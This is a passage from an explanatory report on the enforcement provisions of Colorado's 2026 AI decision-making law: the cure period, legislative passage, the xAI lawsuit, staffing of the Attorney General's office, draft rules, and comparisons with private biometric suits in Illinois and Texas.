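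The draft did not create joint and several liability, which would let the tenant collect the full $10,000 from either company, but left it in place wherever it already applied. A developer would owe nothing under the section if the landlord used the tool in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or contracted for. The draft also voided contract clauses that made one company pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception to protect developers from the cost of unintended uses. Without that rule, a large developer could have used its standard contract to shift its whole share to a small landlord.

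The 2026 Act kept these provisions almost unchanged. KUNC's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026), a public radio report on the bill, described them as a rule for dividing penalties. In the Act's text, they apply to suits alleging discrimination under state law, so they do not govern a case the Attorney General brings over a missing notice.

### How the cure period shrank

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, twelve days before the end of the session and with xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 Act pending. Rodriguez described the bill as "98%" the work group's proposal, The Gazette (2026) reported. Much of the remaining 2 percent concerned notice and cure. The Colorado General Assembly's introduced text differed from the March draft as follows:

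| | Work group's draft, March 2026 | SB 26-189 as introduced, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cure | 90 days | 60 days |
| Notice before a suit | Required, unless the violation was knowing or repeated | Required only if the Attorney General also considers a cure possible |
| Company's written description of its cure | Required | Not required |
| After a timely cure | No civil penalty for that violation, but the Attorney General may still seek an injunction | No suit over that violation |
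| End date | None | January 1, 2030 |
| Yearly report on enforcement | None | From January 2028 |

The end date for the right to cure was added late in the negotiations, but it was in the bill when it was introduced. Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* called the new limits on cure the most significant change to the work group's draft. Rodriguez compared the longer right to cure in that draft to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". He argued that the bill no longer required testing and mainly required companies to tell people about a decision, so companies should know by 2030 whether they were doing that.

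One critic of the end date told KUNC that a deployer should have a chance to fix a problem it might not know about before it faces a fine. That argument will still apply when the law is no longer new, because a business that opens in 2031 can overlook a notice as easily as one that opens in 2027. Rodriguez's answer is stronger for established companies, which will have had three years to learn a short list of duties.

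Most of the changes favored the Attorney General, but the one on injunctions favored companies. Under the March draft, a landlord that sent its missing notices in time would have escaped a penalty, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order it to keep sending them. Until 2030, SB 26-189 bars the suit if the landlord cures in time, so the Attorney General would have to wait for another violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon advised companies that the cure period applies only to civil penalties, which matches the March draft but not the law that passed. The firm also advised that the Attorney General can seek an injunction without waiting, but both texts require the office to wait out any cure period before suing.

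### From introduction to signature

The Senate committee heard the bill on May 5. Both camps were split, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association testified in support, while Consumer Reports, Towards Justice and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. The ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports and Towards Justice had signed the December 2024 letter asking for private suits.

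No amendment changed who could enforce the law or how the cure period worked. The enforcement section in the signed text is almost word for word the one that Rodriguez and Coleman introduced, though a few of the differences could matter in court or to the Attorney General's office.

The work group had used "existing law", the introduced bill used "other law", and the Senate restored "existing law" in several places. The change affects the rules on shared fault. If a later legislature creates a new kind of discrimination claim, a company could argue that those rules do not cover it.

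The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) set the effective date at January 1, 2027, but let four provisions take effect on signing. Two require the Attorney General to write rules, and a third lets the state insurance commissioner write rules on insurers' notices to consumers. The fourth, subsection (6) of the enforcement section, deals with adding parties to a lawsuit. In the work group's draft, subsection (6) was a power to make rules, so the amendment probably kept an outdated subsection number. Read literally, the signed law delays the Attorney General's general rulemaking power, now in subsection (5), until January 2027. The rules the office must adopt by that date rest on the two provisions that require them, which took effect on signing.

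The Senate also added money for the Department of Law. The signed text gives the department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, on the assumption that the law will require the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The Senate passed the bill on May 7 by 34 votes to 1, and the House passed it two days later by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate accepted the House's amendment, which dealt only with the effective date, on May 12. Polis signed the bill on May 14.

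KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reported that both sides were pleased with the bill. Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, called it a compromise, and the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labor and consumer groups, welcomed its passage. The coalition had been "cautiously optimistic" when the bill appeared, according to News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*. One of its members, Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, said then that the coalition would watch the required disclosures to workers, patients and consumers.

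The AFL-CIO had also signed the 2024 letter, but its support for the 2026 bill does not necessarily mean it had changed its mind about private suits. Defeating the bill would not have allowed such suits, because the 2024 Act also barred them and left enforcement to the Attorney General alone. By May 2026 the choice was between the 2024 Act, whose broad duties the legislature had already delayed, and the new bill, whose narrower duties business groups were prepared to accept.

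## Whether one public enforcer is enough

The Attorney General has not yet sued anyone under either AI law, so the evidence on whether the office can enforce them alone comes from its budget, its handling of the 2024 Act and the state's privacy law, and private suits under other statutes.

### Staff and money

The 2026 Act appropriates $46,190 for 2026–27, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 830 hours of work. Not all of those hours are for enforcement, because the office also had to write rules and the duties apply only from January to June of that budget year.

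If it took 40 hours to investigate a company, send it a notice of violation and check whether it has cured the violation, the allotted 830 hours would cover about 20 companies and no lawsuits. One contested case could use all of those hours.

The Attorney General's office can put more people on a case. KRDO's candidate profile *Jena Griswold* says the office has over 700 professionals, but they have other work. The Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado* listed 80 suits against the Trump administration that the office had filed or joined between January 2025 and early September 2026. That number is only a rough sign of strain, because joining a suit with other states may take little time and the lawyers involved may not be the ones who handle consumer cases.

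Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on the same day as the 2026 Act, places a more direct demand on the Attorney General's office. According to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, chatbot operators must send it annual reports, and the office chose to write rules for both laws together.

Successful cases won't pay for more staff, because most penalties go to the state's general fund. A $4 million penalty against the landlord with 200 rejected applicants would be more than 80 times the appropriation, but the office would still need the legislature to give it more money. In private suits, a losing company pays the plaintiff's lawyer, so the number of cases does not depend on the state budget.

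The Colorado Privacy Act is the closest precedent, since it also bars private suits. It took effect in July 2023, and until January 2025 Attorney General Weiser's office had to give companies 60 days to fix a violation. The office began by writing to companies about their duties. In September 2025, it and regulators in California and Connecticut contacted businesses that appeared to ignore browser signals opting users out of data sales.

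Letters work well for an office with few staff, because one lawyer can contact many companies. They also leave little public record, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many companies changed their behavior. The 2026 Act's enforcement reports will help a little by reporting the number of cure periods offered and missed.

### The lawsuit that suspended enforcement

In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the 2024 Act. It argued mainly that the Act violated the First Amendment by pressing developers to change their systems' output. The U.S. Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that the Act denied people equal protection because its definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity. Weiser agreed to a stay of enforcement.

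Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that enforcement was still suspended. The stay mattered even after Polis signed the 2026 Act, because that act repeals the 2024 Act only from January 1, 2027, and the 2024 Act's duties were due to start on June 30, 2026. On a literal reading, the 2024 Act was in force for the six months between those dates. Because the stay bound the Attorney General, the only enforcer, companies had little reason to comply.

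Mills described the suit as a challenge to the 2024 Act, the predecessor of the 2026 Act. If the stay covers only the 2024 Act, it will have no practical effect on decisions made from January 1. If it also covers replacement legislation, the Attorney General may need the court's permission, or a ruling, before enforcing the new duties. The Attorney General's office has promised restraint while companies come into compliance, which suggests that it expects to be able to enforce those duties.

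The original complaints also fit the 2026 Act poorly, because the legislature removed their main targets, the duty of care and the definition of algorithmic discrimination. A company could still argue that the required notices compel speech, but that would be a narrower case.

The Attorney General's agreement in one lawsuit stopped all enforcement of the act, which is the clearest evidence of what can go wrong with a single enforcer. The agreement would not have bound tenants or borrowers if they had their own right to sue, though a final ruling that the law was unconstitutional would have weakened their cases too.

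Weiser had doubts about the 2024 Act well before xAI sued. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called it "a problematic law" and urged legislators to delay it for a year if they could not fix it. The law's only enforcer was therefore also one of its critics, and people who wanted strict enforcement had nobody else to turn to, though his testimony does not show that he would have refused to enforce it.

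### The October 2026 draft rules

Rules can partly make up for the staff shortage by making violations easier to prove. The 2026 Act covers an AI system only if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Proving this for each of 200 rejected applicants could take a lot of work.

The interim draft of October 6 would shift much of that work to companies. According to Crenshaw's comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the draft presumes material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. The company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a reviewer had independently considered substantial other information. In the landlord's case, rejecting an applicant with a low score would raise the presumption if someone had looked at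 the score.

Crenshaw objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger it. The criticism is fair, but the company knows how its reviewer reached the decision and the Attorney General does not. It is reasonable to require the company to produce evidence of how the decision was made, as long as the presumption is not too hard to rebut.

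Other parts of the draft would help rejected applicants directly. Companies would have to name the sources of the personal data they used, including specific data brokers, and give people their scores on request. The Chamber wanted companies to disclose only categories of sources and to withhold the scores, warning that people could use the scores to reverse-engineer a model. The score and its sources could give an applicant the first evidence of discrimination or a false record. The rule would therefore make it easier to sue under older law, even though the 2026 Act creates no new private right to sue.

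The Chamber also asked that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, technology, banking and other business groups raised similar concerns about timing. The rulemaking schedule was tight, since the office issued a revised draft almost two weeks after its September 23 target and the October 26 hearing left about nine weeks before the January 1 deadline for adopting rules.

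EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay thought the draft was a step forward but too lenient. At the hearing, EPIC's Kara Williams said many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Business and consumer groups were now arguing over what the duties should require and when they should begin. The Attorney General can partly settle those questions by rule, but cannot give people a right to sue that the statute does not provide.

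### The next Attorney General

Phil Weiser, who wrote the rules, will have the power to enforce them for only eleven days. KOAA's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General* (2026) reported on November 3 that Griswold, the Colorado secretary of state, was projected to defeat Republican Michael Allen. She takes office on January 12, 2027. Frank (2026) reported in *Phil Weiser easily wins Colorado's governor's race against Victor Marx* that Weiser won the governorship, which will let him sign or veto any change to the 2026 Act.

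Griswold's published priorities overlap with the law's subject matter. In written answers for CPR News' *Colorado Attorney General* (2026), she promised to stop corporate landlords from illegally raising housing costs and to staff an office of workers' rights. In Colorado Newsline's *Candidate Q&A*, she also promised to fight price gouging, wage theft and union busting. Neither set of answers mentions the AI law. An office that concentrates on landlords and employers might find AI violations, or it might assign its staff to overcharging and unpaid wages instead.

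Her transition team gives a slightly better clue. Her campaign's *Attorney General-Elect Jena Griswold Announces Top Hires and Transition Team* lists David Seligman among the team's co-chairs. The Pagosa Daily Post's *Democratic Candidates for Attorney General Critical of Griswold’s Absence* identifies Seligman as executive director of Towards Justice, one of the groups that asked for private suits in 2024. The team also includes Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO and Senate President James Coleman, who cosponsored the 2026 Act. Griswold will probably listen to advocates of strict enforcement, but she will decide whether to assign lawyers to AI cases, and a successor could reassign them.

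### Discrimination suits under older law

People who lost a job or a home because of discrimination do not have to wait for the Attorney General to act. Two federal cases suggest what they can achieve.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

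In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, private plaintiffs changed how a tenant-screening company did business without any AI statute. Rental applicants in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent's scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people with housing vouchers. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, without admitting fault, and agreed to limit its use of scores for voucher holders for five years.

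Both cases reached the developer, which may have sold the same tool to hundreds of employers or landlords. Section 6-1-1707 of the 2026 Act, on shared fault, provides that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" for discrimination under state law when AI materially influenced a decision. A Colorado plaintiff might use those words to sue a developer without showing that it was the employer's agent. The developer would answer that the Act creates no new private right of action, so the section can only divide liability that already exists, and courts will have to decide which reading is right.

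The section protects developers from liability for unintended uses less than it appears to. A developer can be liable if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and the most natural reading is that any one of these is enough. On that reading, a developer that advertises a tool for choosing tenants could not avoid liability by forbidding that use in its contract. The plaintiff must also show that the system materially influenced the decision that broke the law. This may be harder, because it requires evidence of how the landlord made the decision. For three years after a decision, deployers must keep records that show their compliance, and a plaintiff who sues in time could ask the court to order the landlord to produce them.

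The Act's ban on contract terms that shift liability for discrimination does not stop developers or deployers from buying insurance. The exception for unintended uses protects a developer only if it gave deployers the documentation the Act requires. Complying with the Act is not a defense to a discrimination claim, so a landlord that sends every notice on time can still lose such a claim.

People cannot bring a discrimination suit over a missing notice, explanation or human review unless the decision was also discriminatory. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people sue over some inaccurate screening reports, so someone rejected because a report included another person's eviction record may have a claim. But that law does not cover every score a landlord or employer calculates itself.

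Hospitals may be an unintended exception to the Attorney General's exclusive authority. The Colorado General Assembly exempted health-care providers covered by federal privacy law from the enforcement section, except for employment decisions, but still required them to explain how AI affected a patient's eligibility for financial assistance. A violation is still a deceptive trade practice under the Consumer Protection Act. A patient could argue that the exclusive-authority clause does not apply to the hospital, which would leave the ordinary right to sue under section 6-1-113. The hospital would cite section 6-1-1709, which separately provides that the Act creates no new private right of action. The hospital's reading better fits the legislature's evident purpose, but the drafting leaves room for the patient's argument.

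### Private suits in Illinois

Illinois has the longest experience of any state with private suits over a technology notice requirement. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give notice and get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. An injured person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if greater, plus attorney fees. The Act gives the Illinois Attorney General no specific enforcement role.

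Few people sued until 2015, and the number of suits grew quickly after January 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that plaintiffs did not have to prove any harm beyond the violation. Plaintiffs have since brought well over a thousand cases, many against ordinary employers whose workers clocked in with a fingerprint. Facebook settled a suit over face recognition in photographs for $650 million, and users who filed claims received roughly $400 each.

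In 2023 the same court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a separate claim arose with every scan. At $1,000 a scan, a worker who clocked in and out by fingerprint on 250 days could claim $500,000. White Castle, a restaurant chain, estimated that its liability to as many as 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. The company later settled for about $9.4 million, roughly $1,000 per worker. In August 2024 the Illinois legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, which cut the worker's $500,000 claim to $1,000.

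The suits changed what some companies did. In 2022, Clearview AI, which sells a face recognition database, settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing to stop offering the database to most private businesses nationwide. One drawback was that Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois, because the toy recognizes faces. These examples show that companies responded to the risk of suits, but not what share of Illinois employers now ask for consent properly.

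In Texas, unlike Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the state's biometric law. The law dates from 2009, but the first suit under it came thirteen years later, in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what Facebook paid in Illinois. A single public enforcer can therefore win a very large case, but a state office looking for major cases was unlikely to sue employers over fingerprint clocks, as Illinois workers did.

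Private suits in Colorado would probably have resembled those in Illinois much less than business groups might fear. Illinois plaintiffs can recover a fixed sum without proving a loss, which Colorado's section 6-1-113 does not allow. For the landlord's 200 applicants, an Illinois-style award of $1,000 each would total $200,000, even if none of them had lost anything. A Colorado class action over their $50 fees would yield $10,000.

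Requiring plaintiffs to prove a loss would also weaken the deterrent. The coalition's 2024 amendment would therefore have avoided the worst of the Illinois experience, but only the Attorney General could have acted on many missing notices.
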